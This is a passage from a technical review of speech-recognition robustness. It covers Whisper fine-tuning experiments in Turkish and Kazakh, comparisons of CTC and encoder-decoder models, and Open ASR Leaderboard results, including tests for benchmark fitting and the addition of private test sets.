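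### A selection set from the training sources

Developers usually score the versions of a model on a small test set of their own and send only the best one to an outside tester. Gündüz used three sets of 120 clips. One substituted broadcast speech for the private noisy recordings, and its clips came from an in-house pool that also supplied training data.

On the broadcast clips, the model tuned on the most varied mixture had an error rate of 7.52%, compared with 8.00% for untuned turbo and 7.79% for untuned large-v3. On the FLEURS sentences, the tuned model did worse than turbo, with an error rate of 12.24% against 10.92%. Gündüz had already replaced the entry's published weights with the new model's when the FLEURS results arrived.

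A model can't memorize clips held out of its training, but held-out clips from the training sources still share those sources' speakers, microphones, topics and transcription habits, and tuning improves the model on all of these. A test set made of such clips also can't include kinds of speech that the sources lack, so it measures the gains from tuning but not any losses on other speech.

The Turkish evidence for this failure is weaker than the argument for it. A lead of half a point on 120 clips could be due to chance. The leaderboard's maintainer never scored the new model on the private recordings, so the broadcast clips may have correctly predicted its performance there. The model did better on broadcast speech and worse on read sentences, but this doesn't show that the selection set failed at its intended task.

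Gündüz argues that a larger sample from the same sources would not help, because a later model beat its base by 3.2 points on 4,181 held-out clips but did worse on FLEURS. The difference on FLEURS was only 0.08 points, though, which is a tie. The result shows that a large gain on familiar sources may not carry over to other speech, but it doesn't show that the ranking on the larger set was wrong.

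Gündüz is still right that at least one test set should come from a source independent of the training data. The developer should also score the untuned base model on that set. Many developers do neither. BuzzASR, a suite of 102 single-language recognizers, includes a Turkish model tuned from large-v3 on FLEURS and Common Voice. Its model card reports results only on those two collections, where the character error rate fell from 2.42% to 2.0% and from 5.15% to 4.67%. The card warns that results may differ in other domains, but its figures can't show whether the model does better or worse there than untuned Whisper.

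### The repair

For the second attempt, Gündüz assembled 875.2 hours of speech, 12% less than the entry had used. Podcasts fell from 536 hours to 42. YouTube recordings with user-uploaded captions contributed 197 hours, and those transcribed by language specialists contributed 184. The largest part, 254 hours, was still synthetic news. Gündüz removed FLEURS from the training data but used its development set for early stopping.

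The base was now large-v3 instead of turbo. The final model is an average of three versions saved during one training run.

| Test set | Untuned large-v3 (WER, %) | Best single version (WER, %) | Average of three versions (WER, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, full Turkish test set | 8.26 | 8.34 | 8.16 |
| YouTube speech held out from training | 20.28 | 17.06 | 17.01 |
| Synthetic medical speech | 4.68 | 3.88 | 3.71 |
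| Synthetic news held out from training | 6.32 | 4.81 | 4.66 |

The repaired model clearly beat its base on the three sets that resemble its training data and tied with it on FLEURS. It led by 0.10 points on FLEURS, with a 95% interval from 0.20 points worse to 0.40 points better. With different software running the same models, it was 0.21 points worse than the base, a difference also within the range of chance.

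This is an improvement on the earlier models, most of which had lost by whole points. But FLEURS is not a fully independent test of the repaired model, because its development set determined when training stopped, which favors a good result on the matching test set. Gündüz could not get the model scored on the private noisy recordings, so nobody knows whether it would now beat its base model on them.

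The data, the base model, the size of the LoRA adapter and the averaging all changed together, and the result comes from one training run. Gündüz's other experiments narrow down the possible causes:

- Averaging was not the main one, since the best single version had already almost tied with the base on FLEURS.
- Removing all the synthetic speech left the FLEURS result unchanged, at 8.33%. It did raise error by 0.4 points on synthetic medical speech and by 1.3 on synthetic news.
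- Short training is a less likely cause than it first seems. An eight-hour limit ended the run after about a third of the mixture, or some 280 hours, so the model might have kept its abilities simply because it had changed so little. But a later run through the whole mixture improved it further on YouTube speech without measurably widening the gap on FLEURS.

The learning rate, 0.00001, was the same as on the entry's model card. The number of hours can't be the reason either, because the repaired model used fewer. That leaves the broader mixture and the larger base as the main candidates, and no experiment in the paper separates their effects.

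Gündüz has since turned the 20 conditions into a public leaderboard. Developers' records identify the untuned base for four of its models. Of these four, all but the repaired model do worse than their base on recordings with both noise and compression. The leaderboard labels results when training data overlaps with a test set, according to its guide, Turkish ASR Benchmark's *Get a score & publish*. It also lets developers see their score privately before deciding whether to publish it, so weaker results could be left off. Developers could also tune toward the leaderboard's 100 sentences, as they did toward earlier test sets.

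### The same 12.5 hours of Kazakh with different results

To check whether the pattern extended beyond one Turkish project, Gündüz tuned large-v3 on 12.5 hours of Kazakh from FLEURS and Common Voice and ranked the versions on held-out speech from the same two collections. The outside test was KSC2, a Kazakh corpus that other researchers built from six kinds of speech.

WER fell by 1.3 points on FLEURS, from 33.2% to 31.9%, and by 0.9 points on Common Voice, though the Common Voice drop could be chance. On KSC2 it rose by 1.25 points, from 57.4% to 58.6%, with an interval of 0.62 to 1.87. A developer who looked only at the two familiar collections, FLEURS and Common Voice, would have counted the tuned model as an improvement. This shows the selection problem more clearly than the Turkish case does.

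As further support, Gündüz cites *Using Songs to Improve Kazakh Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yeshpanov, 2026), which tuned two versions of turbo on nearly the same 12.5 hours. One was the original model, and the other was a version that someone else had already tuned on KSC2's 1,100 hours. Gündüz cites only the result for the second, whose WER on KSC2 rose from 9.3% to 13.8%. The original model's WER fell from 81.2% to 39.3%.

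The table shows the change in WER for Yeshpanov's models on each part of KSC2, calculated from the published error rates. A minus sign means fewer errors.

| Part of KSC2 | Gündüz, large-v3 (points) | Yeshpanov, untuned turbo (points) | Yeshpanov, turbo already tuned on KSC2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced | +1.1 | −3.0 | +7.5 |
| Parliament | −5.7 | −31.0 | +2.9 |
| Television news | +1.3 | −26.6 | +4.5 |
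| Radio | +1.6 | −29.7 | +1.4 |
| Talk shows | +2.9 | −113.2 | +2.2 |
| Podcasts | +4.0 | −111.0 | +1.9 |

Fine-tuning hurt Gündüz's model most on podcasts, the speech least like the read sentences it was tuned on, but improved its recognition of parliamentary speeches. Gündüz takes this ordering as a sign that the damage grows as speech becomes less like the tuning data. Only the losses on podcasts, television news and crowdsourced speech remain statistically significant after correction for six comparisons.

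The model already tuned on KSC2 shows almost the opposite order, losing the most on crowdsourced speech and little on podcasts and radio. Because KSC2 was its training corpus, it lost part of a narrow specialization rather than the breadth of a general model. Some of the loss may come from transcript format. FLEURS transcripts contain digits and some Latin letters, KSC2's contain neither, and Yeshpanov's normalizer removes only capitals, punctuation and extra spaces. Tuning on Common Voice alone, which has no digits, did not raise error on KSC2, but it used only 0.7 hours of speech.

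Untuned turbo's WER on podcasts and talk shows had been above 160% because it was inventing text, and tuning mostly stopped that. It also improved on the other four kinds of speech and ended far ahead of Gündüz's tuned large-v3, with a WER of 11.8% on FLEURS compared with 31.9%. Large-v3 had evidently learned very little Kazakh with Gündüz's settings, so the experiment shows that light tuning can slightly worsen recognition of unfamiliar speech, but not that tuning on those 12.5 hours must make a recognizer less robust.

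Cheung, Lam and Wu (2026), in *When Does Fine-Tuning Hurt?*, suggest that the outcome depends on how well the base model already handles the language. They tuned Whisper's small model on scripted Cantonese and two other Cantonese collections. Its CER on conversations, which were not in the tuning data, fell from 62.7% to 28.5%. Its CER on Mandarin, which Whisper already recognized well, rose from 9.8% to 12.4%. A weak model has more room to improve and less accuracy to lose. This explanation fits both of Yeshpanov's models, but not Gündüz's large-v3, which started with a WER of 57% on KSC2 and still got worse.

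### An encoder-decoder and a CTC model compared

In the last experiment, Gündüz fine-tuned Whisper and MMS-1B-all, a CTC recognizer from Meta, on the same data. Because MMS had already trained on FLEURS, the tuning and test data came from KSC2, which neither model had seen. The tuning data were 12.5 hours of KSC2's crowdsourced speech, and the test data were its five other kinds of speech. LoRA trained a similar share of each model's weights, 2.0% for Whisper and 1.6% for MMS.

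| Test speech | Whisper, change after tuning (WER points) | MMS, change after tuning (WER points) |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | −10.0 | −3.5 |
| Television news | +1.8 | −4.4 |
| Radio | +3.6 | −3.4 |
| Talk shows | +6.6 | −1.5 |
| Podcasts | +6.7 | −2.9 |
| All five | +2.23 | −3.46 |

All of these changes are too large to be explained by chance differences between test sentences. Gündüz also repeated both tuning runs with three random seeds and got average changes of +2.28 and −3.60, so luck in training doesn't explain them either. Narrow tuning data therefore does not always make a recognizer worse on other speech.

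Gündüz's leading explanation is that tuning can fit the language model in Whisper's decoder to the wording and style of one source, while a CTC model has no such component to overfit. The result agrees with one from English, in which tuning on earnings calls made Whisper worse on the CORAAL interviews but improved an NVIDIA CTC model.

However, the two models also differ in their original training data, training method, output units and room for improvement. MMS may have started with more to learn about the speech in KSC2. Training the same share of each model's weights also does not ensure that tuning changes both models equally.

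Whisper's loss was also much larger when Gündüz counted characters, with CER rising by 7.6 points. Gündüz attributes this to the decoder producing different spellings after tuning. Another possible cause is repeated output, because a long string of repeated letters counts as one wrong word but many wrong characters. *OWSM-CTC* (2024) compared recognizers with and without a decoder and found that the encoder-decoder often got stuck in repetition when translating, while the CTC model almost never did. If tuning made such loops more common, part of Whisper's loss would come from errors in generating text rather than in recognizing speech.

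### What the decoder contributes

Radford and colleagues suspected that Whisper owes part of its robustness to its decoder. They proposed testing this by either training a version of Whisper with CTC and no decoder or adding a language model to an existing encoder such as wav2vec 2.0. Gündüz instead measured what tuning does to two finished recognizers, which doesn't show how much a decoder helps before tuning. It could be true both that a decoder trained on a huge variety of transcripts helps with unfamiliar speech and that narrow tuning takes some of that help away.

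Cheung and colleagues provide more direct evidence that tuning the decoder alone can cause the damage. They tuned Qwen3-ASR, an Alibaba recognizer that already handled Cantonese well, on 6.3 hours of scripted speech, training only its text decoder and keeping the speech encoder frozen.

| Test speech | Untuned (CER, %) | Tuned at the usual learning rate (CER, %) | Tuned at a tenth of that rate (CER, %) |
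|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted, same source as the tuning data | 9.69 | 3.31 | 3.16 |
| Unscripted conversations | 9.09 | 14.12 | 11.77 |

The encoder had not changed, so the model received the same information about the sound, yet it made over 50% more errors on conversations. Calling this loss "acoustic" is misleading. In two of the runs, about half of the increase came from numerals and from Cantonese words that the two collections spell differently, but both tuned models still did much worse than the base model after Cheung and colleagues corrected for that. The conversations come from only six speakers, but every tuned version also did worse than the untuned model on a much larger public benchmark.

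The lower learning rate prevented nearly half of the loss in accuracy on conversations without reducing accuracy on scripted speech. The usual rate was too high for six hours of data, and the same may be true of other experiments that tested only one rate.

*Towards Rehearsal-Free Multilingual ASR* (2024) also points to the decoder. When Whisper was trained on Uyghur, freezing the encoder did little to preserve its Chinese. The smaller models began to transcribe Chinese speech as Uyghur, which is an error in choosing the output language more than in recognizing the words. *DeCRED* adds training signals inside the decoder to improve the language model it learns, and this reduced errors on both in-domain and out-of-domain speech.

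These results don't show that a recognizer needs a decoder to be robust. NVIDIA's CTC model has none and is about as accurate as Whisper across many English test sets. The results also don't show that freezing a decoder would prevent narrowing. When Cheung and colleagues froze Whisper's decoder during updates on outside recordings, error on conversations was slightly higher than with ordinary tuning. However, Whisper was so weak in Cantonese to begin with that freezing its decoder preserved little useful ability.

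Gündüz names two experiments that would help isolate the cause. One is to tune the encoder and decoder of a single model separately. The other is to repeat the Kazakh test with a transducer. This type of recognizer uses the text so far, as Whisper does, but does not use Whisper's attention mechanism to choose which sounds to transcribe next. If the transducer also got worse on podcasts and talk shows, the likely cause would be dependence on earlier text rather than attention.

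## Test results of recognizers released up to December 2026

The third version of OpenAI's largest Whisper model has a word error rate a quarter lower than the second's on clean audiobooks, but the same average error rate on a group of recordings very unlike audiobooks. The gap in error between audiobooks and other speech is harder to trace in newer models, because most of their published scores come from a leaderboard whose test sets are public. Developers can collect similar speech for training, or even train on the test sets, so in 2026 the leaderboard's maintainers began adding recordings they keep private.

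### Four versions of Whisper

Ngo and colleagues list error rates for four large versions of Whisper on the same 14 test sets. The five shifted sets are again Common Voice, CHiME-6, CORAAL and the two versions of AMI.

| Test set | large-v1 (WER, %) | large-v2 (WER, %) | large-v3 (WER, %) | large-v3-turbo (WER, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| LibriSpeech test-other | 5.6 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
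| CallHome | 15.8 | 17.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| AMI, distant microphone | 36.9 | 36.4 | 34.2 | 35.2 |
| CHiME-6 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 26.8 | 27.3 |
| CORAAL | 19.4 | 16.2 | 18.7 | 18.6 |
| VoxPopuli | 7.3 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 12.2 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 21.6 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 21.4 |
| Mean of all 14 sets | 12.2 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 12.1 |

Large-v3 had a lower error rate than large-v2 on 11 of the 14 sets, but CallHome alone accounts for about 70% of the fall in the average error rate. On the five shifted sets, gains on Common Voice and the AMI meetings cancelled out losses on CORAAL and CHiME-6, so the relative robustness of large-v3 over large-v2 is zero. Its effective robustness is lower than large-v2's because its error rate on audiobooks fell. Its error rate on the CHiME-6 dinner parties is 13 times its rate on clean audiobooks, compared with nine times for large-v2.

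The comparison is inexact because the large-v2 figures, like those for the LibriSpeech models, apparently come from the original Whisper paper, and Ngo's team probably tested only the later versions. Small differences in software or in the choice of clips could explain changes of about one percentage point. On CORAAL, large-v2 may be the unusual result, since large-v1 had an even higher error rate than large-v3.

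More training data did not obviously help with the shifted sets either. Ngo and colleagues equate the amount of weakly labeled audio used to train large-v3 with their own million hours, which is about 50% more than the 680,000 hours used for the original Whisper. But OpenAI may have changed the mix of recordings or the training method at the same time.

### The Open ASR Leaderboard

Hugging Face launched the Open ASR Leaderboard in September 2023. It grew out of ESB, and Hugging Face still stores the English test sets under that name. Unlike ESB, the leaderboard ignores punctuation and capitals, and it uses a normalizer based on Whisper's.

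*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the leaderboard as of March 27, 2026, when it had 86 models from 26 organizations. The main English ranking averages WER over eight sets of short clips: the two LibriSpeech test sets, TED-LIUM, AMI, VoxPopuli, GigaSpeech (audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube), and two collections of business speech, SPGISpeech and Earnings22. According to *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), North American and British English dominate these public sets.

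A second English ranking uses long recordings of interviews, earnings calls and TED talks. These models come from the abridged versions of both rankings that Srivastav's team publishes.

| Model | Short clips (mean WER, %) | Long recordings (mean WER, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42 | 9.73 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63 | 11.2 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83 | 7.32 |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.21 | 8.34 |
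| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.32 | 10.7 |
| Distil-Whisper large v3.5 | 7.21 | 11.7 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 7.40 | 12.9 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.44 | 11.2 |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 7.83 | 11.0 |

The short-clip and long-recording rankings agree only moderately. Across the eleven models that appear in both abridged tables, the rank correlation is about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Canary Qwen leads Whisper large-v3 by 1.8 points on short clips but ties with it on long recordings. Distil-Whisper is slightly better than large-v3 on short clips and slightly worse on long recordings.

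The four best models on long recordings are all commercial services. Srivastav and colleagues suggest that the developers may have fine-tuned them for particular domains, but nobody outside the companies knows. The ranking could also depend on how the software divides long recordings, as in the original Whisper comparison, and on how it handles repetitions and false starts.

*Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of 300 recordings of workplace speech. They contain 1,482 values that software would need to get exactly right, such as file paths, phone numbers and command-line options. Whisper large-v3 and Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both have a word error rate near 10%, but Whisper preserves 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%. In March, Parakeet's word error rate on the leaderboard's short clips was more than a percentage point lower than Whisper's.

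A language model judges whether a reader could recover each value from the transcript, so a spelled-out command can still count as correct. It may make mistakes, but these are unlikely to explain a gap of 126 values. Recognizers with equal error rates can therefore make very different kinds of error. It is unclear whether broader training helped Whisper, because Whisper also has more than twice as many parameters as Parakeet and a different type of decoder.

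### Models that reproduce a benchmark's mistakes

The board's maintainers cannot guarantee that developers have kept the test sets out of training. As a partial safeguard, each ranking includes at least one collection whose license forbids commercial use. But a developer can respect that license and still train on the training portions of the other collections.

Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, looked for signs that developers had fitted 11 open models to public benchmarks. They started with VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings whose reference transcripts contain many mistakes. They chose four recognizers that rarely get speech sounds wrong and counted the reference as mistaken wherever all four agreed on a different wording. This flagged 1,113 mistakes, in 40% of the clips and about 3% of the words. In a subset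 used for checking, human annotators had also marked 93% of the flagged mistakes.

A recognizer that follows the sound should seldom reproduce these mistakes. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird) reports that the models that had fitted the benchmark reproduced 18 to 30% of them. The models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli reproduced the mistakes most often.

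In one clip, the speaker says "Thank you, Mr. President", but the reference transcript leaves out "Thank you". The team ran the models on the original recording and then on the same sentence in synthetic voices.

| Voice | Models that left out "Thank you" (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Original recording | 6 |
| Clone of the same speaker | 5 |
| Clone of a parliamentary speaker recorded in 2026 | 1 |
| Generic synthetic voice | 0 |

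All the models can therefore recognize the phrase, but some leave it out when the recording sounds like the benchmark. Adding eight seconds of VoxPopuli audio to the end of a synthetic clip could make a model omit such phrases again. Asking a model to translate the clip into Spanish instead of transcribing it could restore an omitted phrase.

Six of the 11 models left out the phrase in the original recording, but that share probably understates how common the behavior is. Four of the five models that kept the phrase belonged to the panel that flagged the mistakes, and the panel probably flagged this clip because all four had kept it. Of the other seven models, only Whisper large-v3 transcribed the phrase. Those that left it out include the first Cohere Transcribe, which led on short clips in March. Familiar voices may be part of the cause, since 40% of the test speakers in the Hugging Face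 version of VoxPopuli also appear in the training portion.

Lebryk's team also silenced numbers in LibriSpeech recordings. Some of the strongest models still wrote the missing number roughly 30 to 40% of the time. Several did so less often on new audiobook recordings by readers who had recently joined LibriVox. A model could also fill in a number because it has learned the text of an old book. This test is therefore harder to interpret than the one on VoxPopuli, unless the new recordings are of equally familiar books.

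In a third test, the team checked spelling. VoxPopuli's transcripts use "Mr" and LibriSpeech's use "Mister", which sound the same. Some models chose the benchmark's spelling about 90% of the time on both collections, so they could evidently tell the collections apart by sound. A normalizer that treats the two spellings alike removes this advantage from the score, but it can't restore a phrase the model left out.

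Unlike acoustic narrowing, this behavior need not reduce accuracy on other recordings. A model that recognizes a benchmark can reproduce the benchmark's mistakes and still transcribe normally elsewhere. Its benchmark score then overstates its general ability.

Reproducing the errors in VoxPopuli's transcripts probably lowers a model's average WER on the leaderboard only slightly, but enough that it could affect the ranking of the top models. If 3% of the words in the transcripts are wrong, a model that reproduces 18 to 30% of those errors scores about 0.5 to 0.9 points lower on VoxPopuli than one that reproduces none. VoxPopuli is one of eight sets in the main average, so the average falls by about 0.1 points, which was the gap between the first and third models in March. VoxPopuli's errors are far too few to explain Cohere Transcribe's two-point lead over Whisper large-v3, although fitting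 to the other seven sets could add to the effect.

The transcript mistakes may also help explain why VoxPopuli error rose between Whisper large-v2 and large-v3. If the newer model transcribes the audio more faithfully, its output will differ from more of the faulty transcripts. The team tested only large-v3, so this is a guess. The mistakes could hardly explain all of the turbo version's rise of nearly five points.

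Hugging Face has since added a "Benchmark fitting" page to the leaderboard, with results from the tests on VoxPopuli's mistakes and on spelling.

### Private test sets

In May 2026, Hugging Face announced 11 private English test sets in *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*. The sets total about 30 hours and were supplied by two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI. Six contain scripted speech in American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents, and five contain conversations in American, British and Indian accents. Developers submit a model, and Hugging Face runs it on the recordings.

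Hugging Face publishes average scores on the private test sets for scripted, conversational, American and non-American speech. It does not publish scores for individual sets, because developers could use them to tune toward one supplier or accent. By default, the private sets do not count toward the overall average, so a developer can still lead the main ranking by doing well on public data alone. A separate column shows how much each model's rank changes when they are included.

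The two accent averages are not directly comparable because three of the five American sets are conversations, compared with two of the six non-American sets. Conversation is usually harder to transcribe than scripted speech, so the larger share of it tends to raise the American average error rate. A model could have the same average error rate on both groups and still be worse at recognizing non-American accents. Comparing accents separately within scripted speech and within conversation would avoid this problem.

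The suppliers are another possible source of bias. Appen says that one way to game a leaderboard is to collect training data that resembles known test sets, but a commenter on the announcement noted that both suppliers sell speech data to developers for training. Hugging Face asked them not to sell these recordings, but it accepts that similar recordings from the same company could still help a model. This is one reason it used two suppliers and left the private sets out of the default average.

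A model may rank lower on private data because its developer tuned it toward the public sets, or because it is weaker on the accents or conversations in the private ones. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, by Bezzam, Banga and colleagues, describes Indian English and Hindi sets that allow a fairer check. Each set has a public part and a private part with different speakers, 4,888 in total. If a model does much better on the public part, fitting to that part is a likely cause. However, the comparison would not reveal training on similar recordings, which could improve results on both parts.

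*Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced two more varieties of English on November 6. They help fill the gap in accent coverage that *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* had identified a year earlier. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in test conditions, finding that established tests on clean speech miss failures that appear with accents, emotional speech, noise and conversation.

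### The newest models and their training data

Cohere released Transcribe 2 on December 7, 2026, and describes it as the most accurate open-weight model on the leaderboard. *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (Faisal, 2026) gives the model's average English WER as 4.39%, behind only two commercial services, and the first Transcribe's as 6.26%. The first Transcribe had scored 5.42% in March, and the difference is probably due to changes in the leaderboard's test sets or scoring. Voice Code Bench, on which two well-known models have error rates near 10%, was added to the English results five days before the release. Averages from different months therefore can't be used to measure how much recognizers have improved, but Cohere's two models can be compared if both December figures use the same tests.

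Scores in other European languages are lower still. KIberblick's *Cohere Transcribe 2* (2026) reproduces Cohere's comparison across six languages, with averages of 2.45% for ElevenLabs Scribe v3, 2.55% for Transcribe 2 and 2.61% for Mistral's Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3. In March, all of the board's non-English test sets were recordings of people reading aloud. If that was still true in December, these scores, like the old LibriSpeech scores, are weak evidence of how well the recognizers transcribe conversation.

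Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) reports that the company's latest model has an average WER of 4.5% on read speech in 64 languages from FLEURS, lower than Scribe v3, Whisper large-v3 and recent models from Google and OpenAI. This headline figure averages the error rates of individual sentences, so one mistake in a short sentence counts more than in the usual calculation. The model's first place on an outside leaderboard of unscripted conversations in 21 languages is better evidence of robustness. Microsoft also reports the lowest error of any tested model on WildASR, a synthetic benchmark that varies noise, accents and other factors separately.

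The Microsoft announcement gives no training hours or sources, so it can't show whether more audio, more varied audio or tuning produced these results. The tables in the leaderboard paper list each model's encoder, decoder, speed and number of languages, but not its training data.

Comparing models from the same developer only slightly narrows the possible causes of a lower error rate. IBM's Granite Speech 4.0, with one billion parameters, averaged a 5.52% error rate on short English clips in March, while the older 3.3 version, with eight billion, averaged 5.76%. A larger model is evidently not necessary for a lower error rate, but the improvement could have come from better data, a better design or closer fitting to the public sets.

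NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT has 0.6 billion parameters in both its second and third versions. The second handles only English and had an error rate of 6.05%, while the third handles 25 languages and had 6.32%. The error rate of NVIDIA's Canary 1B likewise rose from 6.50% to 7.15% when its coverage grew from four languages to 25. Srivastav and colleagues attribute the higher error rates to the wider language coverage. Adding languages is different from adding varied English recordings, and may even leave less capacity for them in a model of fixed size. Testing this would require training both versions of a model on the same English audio.
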